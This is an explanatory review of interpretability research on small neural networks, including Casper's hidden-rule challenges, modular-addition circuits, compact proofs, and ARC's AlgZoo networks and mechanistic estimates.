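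The label is 1 if the final score is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. For x = 30 and y = 10, step 1 adds nothing because 900 is more than 632, and step 2 subtracts 2. Step 3 subtracts 1, because 30 to the power 1.5 is about 164.3 and 164 leaves a remainder of 4. The score is now −3. Step 4 does nothing because the score is not below −3, so the label is 0. If x stays at 30 and y is 40, step 1 adds 3, the final score is zero, and the label is 1.

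Steps 1 and 2 draw curved boundaries across the grid, and step 4 draws a straight one. Step 3 depends only on x and jumps about as x increases, which cuts the picture into horizontal bars with irregular spacing. A few rows show the effect:

| x | Labels as y runs from 0 to 112 |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0 up to y = 1, then 1 up to y = 48, then 0 |
| 19 | 1 up to y = 3, then 0 up to y = 51, then 1 |
| 30 | 0 up to y = 20, then 1 |
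| 111 | 0 throughout |

In the table for modular addition, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. In the table for this rule, no single shift turns each row into the next, and rows 16 and 19 are close to opposites. There is also no theorem that gives natural coordinates for this rule.

The network was again a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, this time with eight attention heads and 1,024 neurons. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 pairs, using code adapted from Nanda's work on grokking. It labelled 98.6% of the whole grid correctly, and nearly all of its roughly 180 errors were beside the curved boundaries.

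Casper published the network with pictures of the correct labels and the network's own labels. To win, an entrant had to find the program that generated the correct labels and explain the network's mechanism, with evidence. Casper expected the objection that an imperfect network might not contain his rule at all. He replied that this was part of the point, because the networks that engineers work with do not usually learn a neat program. Nanda helped to pay for the prizes.

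### Two filters and an AND

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved this challenge and a companion challenge on images in about 24 working hours each, plus a few more days of testing and writing. Heimersheim published their account of the transformer in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (May 2023).

They first froze the attention layer by replacing the shares of attention that each head gives to x and y with their averages over the whole grid. Accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 92.7%. With the shares fixed, the input to the neurons is a list of numbers looked up for x plus a list looked up for y. No quantity that depends on x is multiplied by one that depends on y, whereas such products were the hard part of the modular addition network.

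Next they looked for the directions in which this activity varied most, and found that two were enough to separate the 0s from the 1s almost completely. Along each direction, every value of x contributes one number and every value of y contributes another. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn called the two sums filters, and the network's answer is approximately

label = 1 if f₁(x) + g₁(y) > t₁ and f₂(x) + g₂(y) > t₂

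where t₁ and t₂ are fixed thresholds. The neurons do little more than compute the "and". This formula agreed with the frozen network on 97.9% of pairs and with the original network on 91.5%. It needs four lists of 113 numbers, or 452 numbers in all, to stand in for 12,769 labels.

Such a formula could produce the rows in the table. For a fixed x, f₁(x) only sets how large g₁(y) has to be. If g₁ rises with y and g₂ falls, both conditions hold only in a middle stretch of the row, as in row 16. The f values come from a lookup table, so they can change arbitrarily from one x to the next, and the network needs no formula to produce them.

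The solvers tested their account with causal scrubbing, a method that replaces a network's internal activity with activity from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. They replaced everything outside the two directions at random. Within the two directions, they swapped a filter's value for any other on the same side of its threshold. Where one filter already forced the answer to 0, they let the other take any value. With all these swaps made at once, the network still performed at about 94%. In another test, they pushed the activity in random directions, and their formula predicted the change in the label for small pushes but not for large ones.

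This is good evidence that they had found most of the mechanism, but the evidence for modular addition is stronger, because that network's loss improved when Nanda and colleagues replaced its output scores with their formula. A high percentage is also easier to reach when there are only two possible answers. Random guessing gets half of Casper's labels right, but less than 1% of sums modulo 113.

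Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover the rule. They argued that nobody could read it off the weights, because the network had mostly memorised its training pairs in compressed form and filled in the rest by interpolation, based on the labels of neighbouring pairs.

### What counts as solving it

Casper declared the challenge solved, with a caveat. He thought the work was excellent and saw little room to improve on it, but he drew a pessimistic lesson. In his view, researchers who pick tasks with neat solutions have encouraged the belief that networks discover programs, whereas this network appeared to interpolate. If most networks work this way, researchers should not expect to find in them anything like the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. Casper added that the result also weakens the hope for "microscope AI", in which people would learn new facts about the world by studying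 trained networks, since even a perfect understanding of this network would not have led anyone to his rule.

The solvers did not consider this a failure. They had set out to explain what the network does, and had mostly done so. The rule was a fact about the training data, and they did not expect knowing it to help them predict the network.

Casper's rule agrees with the network on 98.6% of the grid, while the solvers' formula agrees with it on 91.5%, so the rule is better for predicting the network's labels. But the rule is wrong about the mechanism, because nothing in the network takes square roots or divides by 8, and it doesn't explain why the errors fall where they do. If reverse-engineering means recovering the computation that the network runs, the solvers have the better claim to have done it. Casper also has a fair point. The modular addition result impressed people partly because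 it recovered something that looked like an algorithm, and four lists of numbers don't look like one.

### A second account of the same network

After Casper published his rule, another researcher spent about a month on the same transformer and argued that it does contain a coherent algorithm, which works row by row.

Every row of the grid follows one of six patterns: all 0, all 1, a single change in either direction, or two changes, as in rows 16 and 19. A program could store the pattern for each x and the values of y, up to two, where the label changes. In the second account, the network approximates this with a few types of neuron. One type pushes the output toward 1 along a whole row, others push it toward 0 from the left or right edge, and another pushes it toward 1 from the right. A row like 16 comes from strong pushes toward 0 at both edges combined with a weaker push toward 1 along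 the whole row.

With the other 1,020 neurons switched off, four neurons matched the full network's answers on 98.7% of pairs. That would be weak evidence by itself, because the researcher deliberately picked those four from about 45 billion possible sets of four. The evidence is stronger because most of the strongly active neurons fell into families that resembled the chosen ones.

He also found that attention mattered more than the solvers had thought. Freezing all eight heads left 92.9% of the network's answers unchanged, freezing all but one left 97.1%, and freezing all but two left 98.9%. Those two heads seem to carry information about y. A simple classifier applied to the activity after the attention layer identified x every time but y only 78% of the time.

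That result helps answer Casper's question of why the network learned the irregular bars so well but made mistakes along the curves. The bars depend on x alone, and each x appears in about 56 training pairs, so the lookup table can store the bars without a formula. To place a curved boundary correctly, the network would have to know y more precisely than it does. Its success on the bars is therefore not evidence that it discovered the periodic term in Casper's rule. It also cannot have learned the bars by interpolating between neighbouring values of x, because neighbouring rows often have different labels. It seems to look x up and interpolate only along y. Since the input symbols carry no order, it first had to learn from the labels which values of y are neighbours.

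The difference between interpolation and a program is smaller here than one would think from the argument between Casper and the solvers. Each of Casper's boundaries compares a function of x with a function of y. The condition x² < 200√y, for example, is the same as −x² + 200√y > 0, which is a filter of the form that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found, with f(x) = −x² and g(y) = 200√y. The network could have represented that boundary perfectly if its lists had followed those curves. The second researcher found rough traces of this. For one neuron, the contributions of x and y added up to a nearly constant amount along the line x + y = 133, which is the straight boundary in step 4. He also set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it reproduced Casper's rule without error. This shows that such a network can represent the rule, but not that training would produce it.

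He acknowledged that he could confirm little of this. He noted that if his account is right and the earlier one is wrong, then a wrong explanation had passed causal scrubbing. The two accounts may conflict less than this suggests, since both start by looking up a number for x and a number for y and adding them, and they differ mainly in how they describe the next step. Casper welcomed the second account and remarked on how differently the two projects had described the same process.

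All of this evidence comes from one network and one rule, which Casper had deliberately kept from being too simple. Training may have stopped before the network reached its simplest solution. The second researcher suspected that longer training, smaller batches or using the whole grid would make the lists smoother. It is also possible that no much simpler solution existed, because a rule that takes a few lines of Python is not necessarily simple for a network to implement. Step 3 is one short expression in code, but a lookup table stores it as 113 arbitrary values, and weight decay does not favor the expression.

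Casper removed the symmetry and known mathematics of modular addition, hid the rule from the analysts, and asked the network for a yes or no instead of one of 113 answers. He kept the small grid, the small network and the single task. Analysts could still explain most of what the network did without the symmetry and the mathematics, so neither was necessary for an explanation. But the symmetry and the mathematics may well be why the explanation of modular addition was so exact.

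### The image challenge

The companion challenge had a clearer outcome. Casper took MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, and used another secret rule to label about half of the pictures 1 and the rest 0. He then trained a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, which matched the labels on 95.58% of test pictures. He gave one picture, a handwritten "1", as a hint.

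Heimersheim and Hobbhahn plotted in two dimensions the activity of the 200-neuron layer just before the output. The pictures formed a V, with those labelled 0 at the corner and those labelled 1 along the two arms. The researchers sorted the neurons into 48 that respond to pictures resembling the hint, 31 that respond to pictures resembling its photographic negative, and 121 that do nothing useful. If either of the first two groups fires strongly, the network outputs 1.

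From this they inferred a rule. Multiply each pixel of a picture by the matching pixel of the hint minus one half, add up the results, and label the picture 0 if the total falls in a middle band. Casper's rule used different words. He had measured the distance between each picture and the hint by adding up the differences between their pixels, and had labelled small and large distances 1 and medium distances 0. The two are nearly the same. If v is a pixel of the picture and t the matching pixel of the hint, with 0 for black and 1 for white, then whenever t is exactly 0 or 1

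|v − t| = t − 2v(t − ½)

The distance summed over the picture equals a constant minus twice the solvers' total, so a middle band in one corresponds to a middle band in the other. The two measures differ only where the hint has grey pixels. Casper confirmed that the solvers had found his rule.

The interventions supported the mechanism. Setting the neurons for negatives to their lowest observed activity reduced the network to chance on pictures that resembled the negative and barely affected its accuracy on the others. Doing the same to the 48 neurons for the hint had the reverse effect. Under causal scrubbing, 93% to 94% of the labels stayed the same.

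Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, and it does count against his suspicion that the methods work only on tasks their users have chosen. The evidence is weaker because the rule fits in one sentence and the hint revealed its main ingredient. One entrant found the rule from the hint by experimenting with the network's inputs and outputs, without looking inside it. Casper regretted giving the hint, though he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have solved the challenge without it. He also reported that several other people had tried one or both challenges and got stuck, so the result depended partly on the solvers' skill.

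Networks trained on the same pictures can be much harder to interpret. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, a team described trying to understand networks trained on MNIST in the ordinary way, with no secret one-sentence rule to find. The neurons seemed inscrutable once a network had a hidden layer, and the team eventually moved on to language models.

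### Extracting programs from many networks

Two networks are a small sample, and others have since produced larger samples. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* still publishes a small network for people to reverse-engineer in most months of 2026. The solvers do not choose the tasks, which addresses Casper's complaint about selection. But the tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list or counting its distinct symbols, have simple known algorithms, so his complaint about guessable solutions still applies.

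Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic attempt in *Opening the AI black box*. Their system, MIPS, tries to automate what Casper had called the hard step. It trains a network on a task and then turns the network into a short Python program.

MIPS uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each item to the next. The hidden state is a set of numbers that serves as memory. For each task, MIPS searches for the smallest network that reaches 100% accuracy, simplifies its weights, and records the hidden states that occur as it runs. These often form tight clusters. MIPS tries to interpret the clusters either as combinations of bits or as points on an evenly spaced grid, which it labels with whole numbers. It can then represent the network as a table that gives the next state for each state and input, and it searches for the shortest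 formula that reproduces the table.

Binary addition is one of MIPS's successes. The network's hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The resulting program adds the two incoming bits and the carried bit at each position, much as children learn to add in columns, though nobody had supplied that method.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks on the researchers' list, where solving meant producing a program that was always right. Grouped by kind, the results were very uneven:

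| Kind of task | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the current or an earlier item | 7 | 7 |
| Summing all items so far, or the last few | 7 | 7 |
| Bit-by-bit logic | 4 | 4 |
| Parity (whether a count is odd or even) | 7 | 5 |
| Differences, equality and absolute values | 5 | 4 |
| Simulating simple physics | 4 | 3 |
| Adding numbers written in base 2 to base 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Keeping a running total modulo 3 to modulo 8 | 6 | 1 |
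| Minimum, maximum and majority | 5 | 0 |
| Recognising patterns or types of number | 6 | 0 |
| Dividing a binary number by 3, 5 or 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Counting even numbers, and reducing an image to black and white | 2 | 0 |

The running totals are the tasks most similar to modular addition. MIPS succeeded with modulo 3 and failed with 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, although all of them have the symmetry that made the larger network readable. One possible reason is that MIPS looks for bits and evenly spaced grids, and has no template for numbers arranged in a circle. A person who knew to look for circles might well have done better. If so, modular addition was easy partly because people's tools suited it.

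Michaud and colleagues describe two main kinds of failure. In some networks the hidden states nearly formed clean clusters but were too noisy, so the table had a few wrong entries and no exact formula fitted it. They remark that a person could still recognize the function from such a table. Other networks, including those trained on the majority tasks, where the answer is the most frequent number so far, stored information in continuously varying quantities that MIPS was not built to read. The count of 32 therefore measures what one automatic method could explain, and a patient human would probably have explained more.

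The choice of tasks also favoured MIPS. The researchers wrote the list by hand, preferred functions that they thought their type of network would learn easily, and dropped every task on which training did not reach perfect accuracy. Even so, MIPS failed on almost half. The researchers did publish the full list, including the failures, so readers can see a success rate, whereas most papers on small networks report a single success. In the published version of *Opening the AI Black Box*, they call MIPS a proof of concept and do not claim to have solved automatic reverse-engineering.

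Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence on whether networks interpolate or run programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, they trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks and translated them into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The literal translation is enormous, so they deleted every part they could without changing the network's behaviour, and replaced learned tables with standard operations where possible. They accepted a program if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

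The method often recovered a short, readable program from networks that still gave correct answers on inputs longer than any in their training. One of these programs computed the majority by counting each symbol's occurrences and choosing the most frequent symbol. MIPS had failed every time on this kind of task. The method failed on networks that did not generalise to longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues suggest that these rely on more tangled mechanisms.

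If that pattern holds, Casper and his critics may both be describing real networks, and a network's behaviour outside its training range would be a clue to which kind it is. Casper's transformer can't be tested this way because it has no symbols for numbers beyond 112, and neither can the modular addition network. The translation also needs the network's layer normalisation to behave almost like a fixed rescaling, which Huang and colleagues found tends to be true of networks that handle longer inputs. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a limit of the method rather than the absence of a program.

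## Checking every possible input

The people who solved Casper's challenge could test each idea on all 12,769 number pairs, and Nanda and colleagues could do the same for modular addition. Few networks that people care about allow this, so it matters how much of the success came from being able to check every input and how much from the network's small size.

### What a complete table allows

Nanda and colleagues could measure the effect of an ablation on every possible input, whereas a test on a sample leaves a critic free to ask about the other inputs. For example, they removed each of the 56 frequencies from the output scores in turn, and only removing a key frequency harmed performance.

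The researchers could also plot the complete behaviour of any part of the network on a 113 by 113 grid, with a along one side and b along the other. In these plots, one head's attention to a forms a regular pattern with frequency 35, and one neuron's activity forms a pattern with frequency 42. An exception anywhere in the grid would be visible. The Fourier measurements also depended on the complete grid, because each coefficient is a sum over all the pairs, and waves of different frequencies cancel exactly in that sum only if no pair is missing.

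However, a complete table shows only what a network outputs, before and after someone changes the network. Two explanations that predict the same answer for every input will both pass a test on all of them. The shuffle networks also had a complete table, and three teams still disagreed about their mechanism.

The advantage disappears quickly as tasks grow:

| Input | Possible inputs |
|---|---|
| Two numbers modulo 113 | 12,769 |
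| Three numbers modulo 113 | 1,442,897 |
| Four numbers modulo 113 | 163,047,361 |
| Five numbers modulo 113 | about 18 billion |
| Ten tokens of text, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 10⁴⁷ |

A computer can still easily check every combination of three numbers. There are too many possible texts of any useful length to check them all, so an analyst of a language model sees each neuron's activity on only a sample and has to guess at the rest.

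### A proof that explains nothing

Running the modular addition network on every pair of inputs measures its accuracy exactly. The same procedure would work equally well on a network that had memorised the whole table, or on one whose internals nobody could inspect, so it doesn't show how the network gets its answers.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this observation into a way of grading explanations. An analyst who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input, because the explanation shows which checks they can skip. The better the explanation, the less computation the proof takes.

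Their proofs combine a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The researchers measure how much computation the program takes and how close its number is to the true accuracy. A program that always returns zero takes almost no computation but is useless, while one that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation a proof would need. An explanation of the network is useful to the extent that it allows a program to get close to the true accuracy with less computation than checking every input.

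They tried this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, that find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and four was the longest sequence for which checking every input was practical. The mechanism is simple. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the head then copies what it attends to.

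Gross and colleagues first used only the fact that attention outputs a weighted mixture. This let them show that a network that is right on certain simple sequences is also right on the more varied ones built from the same numbers. The simple sequences contain at most three distinct values (the largest number, the last number and one other), so the program has far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs also used the description of the mechanism, replacing parts of the network with simplified versions and assuming the worst case for whatever the simplification left out.

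| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the description of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Of the 102 proof strategies the team compared, those that used more knowledge of the mechanism tended to be shorter. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that matched the description of the mechanism more closely. This suggests that the method measures understanding.

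The weak point of such proofs is noise, the small differences between a simplified matrix and the real one. A proof has to assume that these differences combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst case for their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't accumulate. That would be a serious problem for large networks, which have many more places for errors to build up.

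The program that Wu and colleagues wrote for the shuffle networks follows this method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however it was found.

### The step that the table had hidden

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to modular addition in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They found that Nanda and colleagues had described the neurons' inputs and outputs, and confirmed the description on the complete table, but had not explained why weighted sums that the network cuts off at zero should add up to cos(w(a + b)). Yip and colleagues argued that evaluating the neurons on every possible input amounts to a "null interpretation", because it requires no insight into how they work.

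They studied a simpler design, with modulus 59 and attention fixed to weight a and b equally. Attention in such a network cannot multiply, and the network learns a variant of the rotation method that Ziqian Zhong and co-authors had named the pizza algorithm in 2023. This variant averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it. In the earlier example, where 5 and 4 modulo 7 sit at 257.1 and 205.7 degrees, the midpoint lies in the direction of 231.4 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. (The midpoint can also point exactly opposite to the average angle, but doubling gives the same result because the extra half turn becomes a full turn.) The neurons therefore only have to double an angle.

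Yip and colleagues worked out how they do it. Each neuron has a preferred angle θ and fires most strongly when the midpoint lies in that direction. Its output weights favour the candidate answers that lie at the angle 2θ. If the preferred angles are spread evenly round the circle, the neurons near the midpoint's direction fire together, and their combined vote is centred on twice its angle. With infinitely many neurons the sum becomes an integral, which has an exact value:

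∫ ReLU(cos(s − θ)) cos(wc − 2θ) dθ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here s is half of w(a + b), and θ runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the familiar score for candidate c. In the pizza algorithm, the network also multiplies this score by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it only approximates the integral, much as adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The trained weights fitted this picture well. For one key frequency, the neurons' output angles were almost exactly twice their preferred angles, and the preferred angles were roughly evenly spaced.

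This explanation allows a proof that takes less computation. The curve under the integral has a known maximum steepness, so the width of a rectangle limits its error. One pass over the neurons can therefore bound the error for every a, b and c. Running the network on all 3,481 input pairs would require computing about 1.8 million activations across its 512 neurons.

The true error was between 3% and 5%, depending on the frequency, while the proof's upper bounds ranged from 48% to 70%. Any bound below 100% still shows that the explanation captures something real. The bounds are loose because some rectangles overshoot and others undershoot, and the researchers found no computationally efficient way to account for the cancellation. They say they do not completely understand how the network arranges its rectangles.

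The explanation also accounted for the odd fact that the networks' real output scores fitted the original rotation formula better than the pizza formula (98% of the variance explained, against 86%). The pizza method produces almost no signal when two points are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, and that this wave supports the correct answer in exactly those cases.

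They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks with different random starts. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron wrote the same frequency it read, as the account requires. In those 100, the rectangle sums came within 10% of the true integrals for 82% of the key frequencies. The account therefore describes most of the networks, but not all. It also doesn't transfer directly to the network trained modulo 113, where attention supplies some of the products that the pizza networks lack.

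Nanda and colleagues had published their analysis almost two years earlier. This step was easy to skip because a complete table of inputs let them confirm what the neurons did without explaining how. On a task with no complete table, the missing explanation would also have left a gap in the evidence. The step later proved to have a neat solution, but only because modular addition can be represented on a circle, where the integral has an exact value. The number of neurons also helped. More neurons make thinner rectangles and a better match to the formula, so a bigger network was easier to explain here.

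### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

If small size made modular addition easy to interpret, much smaller networks should be easier still. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to predict what AI systems will do from their internals, tested something close to this. In January 2026, it entered a debate about how ambitious interpretability should be by publishing *AlgZoo*, a set of trained recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The modular addition network has about 227,000.

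ARC has spent most of its time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.5, 0.2, 1.1, the answer is the first position. The network reads the numbers one at a time and keeps a hidden state of d neurons. At each step it mixes the old state with the new number and applies ReLU, using the same weights every time. After the last number, an output matrix turns the state into one score for each position. For n numbers, the network has d + d² + nd parameters. That is 10 for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten numbers.

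The inputs are real numbers that ARC draws from a bell curve. There are infinitely many of them, so nobody can check every input, even though the networks are tiny.

### What ARC counts as understanding

ARC wants an explanation to produce a "mechanistic estimate" of the network's accuracy, meaning one deduced from the weights rather than inferred from the network's results on sample inputs. For a network that chooses between ten answers, "10%" is a mechanistic estimate, but a very poor one. ARC grades estimates in two ways.

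The more practical way is to compare the estimate with random sampling. Running a network on random inputs gives an estimate of its accuracy, which improves with more computation. A good explanation should come at least as close to the true accuracy with the same amount of computation. ARC cares about this partly because sampling is bad at measuring rare events, such as an AI system misbehaving once in a million uses.

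ARC's stricter test, surprise accounting, measures surprise in bits. An analyst counts one bit for each yes-or-no check that could have gone either way, and about eleven bits for finding that two numbers agree to within one part in 2,048, since 2,048 is 2¹¹. The analyst then adds any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it, which roughly measures how far training had to narrow down the possible weights. If the total is higher, some of the network's success still looks like luck.

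The 10-parameter network passes both tests. With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one, so the network only has to tell which number is smaller. The difference between its two output scores is made of flat pieces, and the boundaries between the pieces are straight lines from the origin. On each piece the difference has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive. The network is right whenever this has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. On four of the pieces it is enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. On the other two, the coefficients have to be nearly equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network's dividing line is therefore tilted very slightly away from the true one, and it is wrong only on the thin wedges in between. These take up about 1 part in 2π × 2,048 of the circle of possible directions, or roughly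 1 in 13,000. That is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network.

Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match the precision of a handful of arithmetic operations. ARC counted 14 bits for checking the signs and some of the sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons on four pieces, and about 22 for the near-equality on two. The total of about 40 is, in ARC's view, a plausible match for the optimisation that produced the network.

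ARC concedes that this was close to brute force, since it checked the pieces one by one. The approach fails for longer lists because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the checking. The resulting estimate roughly matched the one from sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

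### The network that ARC could not explain

The 432-parameter network is 95.3% accurate on lists of ten numbers. ARC did find some parts with clear roles. Neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step (or zero, if every number was negative), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. On the list 0.5, 0.2, 1.1, they finish at 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1. Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 6, for example, compares the newest number with the largest number that remains when the previous one is left out. These leave-one-out maximums are useful for the task because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum.

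ARC used the idea to build a network by hand with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network connect densely with one another, and ARC could not match them to the neurons of its own design. It also had no account of how the approximation errors combine, the same difficulty Gross and colleagues had met. ARC says a mechanistic estimate for this network as good as sampling would be a major research breakthrough, and it publicly challenged others to produce one. It suggested testing any method on many copies of the network with noise in their weights, to rule out lucky guesses.

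ARC mentions modular addition and the shuffle networks as earlier attempts at full understanding, but says the field is still not close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks in its sense. It does not assess the modular addition work separately. By ARC's definition, the work of Nanda and colleagues seems to fall short, because they measured the network's loss and the effect of each replacement by running the network instead of deducing its accuracy from the weights. This hardly mattered with only 12,769 input pairs, because running them all is quick and gives an exact result. The program by Wu and colleagues comes closer, because it derives a lower limit on accuracy from the weights without running every input, but it does not estimate the accuracy itself.

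So ARC's failure with 432 parameters is partly the result of a stricter standard, but the analysis would be unfinished by the standard of the 2023 work too, because most of the neurons are unexplained. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a complete table, since the AlgZoo networks also lack the exact symmetry of addition and make mistakes that any full explanation has to cover. It does show that a small number of parameters isn't enough to make a network easy to understand.

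### Attempts since

Readers attempted the challenge in the comments under ARC's post. One found that a simple formula explained about 99% of the variation in the input to four of the neurons. The formula combines the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce the formula and had not examined much of the rest of the network.

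Martin Keane argues that the hidden state travels along a spiral as the network reads the list, so that its angle encodes how long ago the second-largest number appeared, and the output matrix converts the angle into a position. A shift about a quarter of the size separates lists where the largest number comes first from lists where it comes second. If he is right, this network also stores information as an angle, although its task is not cyclic. He also found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged the accuracy, so the network has little redundancy.

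A reply to Keane asked whether he could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, and pointed out that he would have to deduce the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. He then worked out which neurons switch on at each step, so for a given order of events he could treat the network as a chain of ordinary matrix multiplications. For lists where the largest number came first, three directions explained 94% to 98% of the variation in the output scores. This is progress on the mechanism, but his comments don't give the estimate that ARC asked for.

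ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of matching random sampling and discusses progress on networks with random weights and on trained networks with two layers. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a random network without running it, and for wide networks its estimates are more accurate than sampling. ARC then launched a contest with the competition site AIcrowd to improve on this method. The contest's page describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard", and explains that ARC's existing methods break down as networks get deeper.

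The contest's first phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The entrant jamesrahenry reports in *predicting a network without running* that formulas alone lost to careful sampling in this phase. Another team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with its exact value and found that even this version would have finished about fifth. jamesrahenry also measured that sampling overtakes formulas at about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide and at more than 48 layers in networks 1,024 neurons wide.

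These are one contestant's measurements on random networks, and trained networks may behave differently. But they are consistent with the work by Yip and colleagues, where having many neurons made the explanation more exact. The modular addition network has one layer and 512 neurons. ARC's 432-parameter network applies its 16 neurons ten times in sequence, so it is much narrower and effectively deeper. This may make it harder to explain, even though it has about 1/500 as many parameters.

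## A network with one task, trained until little else remained

The modular addition network was trained on one task, and by the end of training it contained little unrelated to that task. Both facts resulted from the training setup, which researchers can change. Since 2023, several teams have trained similar networks with a different design, a second task, a second vocabulary, or images instead of symbols. Another team has trained transformers on symbols that have no fixed meaning.

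### What weight decay removed

Nanda and colleagues tracked the change from memorised answers to the rotation algorithm with two measurements. For the excluded loss, they deleted the five key frequencies from the output scores and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the restricted loss, they kept only those frequencies and a constant.

While the network was memorising, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was not yet using the key frequencies. In the next phase, called circuit formation, the training loss stayed flat while the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network still answered its training pairs correctly, but it relied more and more on the rotation algorithm. In the last phase, cleanup, the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply and the weights became much more concentrated on a few frequencies.

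Weight decay probably drove both circuit formation and cleanup, because the weights shrank during both phases. Networks with weaker weight decay took much longer to grok. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking without regularisation, but they cite an argument by Thilak and co-authors that it can occur without explicit regularisation, through an anomaly in the training procedure that may have a similar regularising effect.

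Cleanup made the analysis easier because it removed most of what the researchers' explanation does not cover. Before cleanup, they would have found the rotation algorithm mixed with memorised answers, and the frequency plots would have been less sparse. In the finished network, they deleted everything except the key frequencies from the output scores, which by their count removed about 95% of the frequencies. The loss fell by 70%, to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The absolute improvement was tiny, since the network already gave the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%, but it shows that the deleted frequencies did nothing useful. The same test would be harder to interpret in a network that performs several tasks, because the parts left out of an explanation of one task may be used for another.

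### Neurons to spare

Networks that have to represent many things often store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and one neuron responds to several unrelated things. This is called superposition, and it is a major reason individual neurons in language models are hard to interpret.

The modular addition network did not need superposition, since it had 512 neurons to compute ten quantities. The 44 neurons that specialised in frequency 14, for example, affected the output scores almost entirely through the cosine and sine of that frequency, so the researchers could study them separately from the rest.

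Two later findings suggest that this tidiness depended on the network's design. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained many networks of different types and sizes. In narrow one-layer networks, some neurons carried a weaker second frequency, and this became rarer as the layers got wider. They also found that a network with one hidden layer and no trainable lookup table at the input learns every available frequency, which would be 56 for modulus 113. Adding a trainable lookup table or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and they do not know why. Without its lookup table, the original network might not have had a short list of key frequencies to find.

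Even without superposition, the network was not easy to work out. Pearce and colleagues wrote that finding the construction in their own, smaller network was not trivial, although the generalising network had no superposition. They were surprised that it had taken so long, since many people had been studying the problem for about 18 months. They were also unsure whether crisp explanations would be possible for more complex networks. The difficulty they described suggests that untangling overlapping features in a language model would still leave much of the work to do. Yip and colleagues later found a step in the neurons' computation that earlier work had left unexplained, which supports this view.

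### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared the rotation algorithm, which they called the Clock, with the Pizza, which uses the midpoint of the two inputs' points on the circle. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with fixed attention that weights a and b equally. Both kinds could place the numbers on circles and reach perfect accuracy.

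One test compared how a candidate answer's score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The two responses must be identical if the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, but they usually differ if it multiplies them. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, the network with fixed attention scored 99.4% and the network with ordinary attention scored 33.4%.

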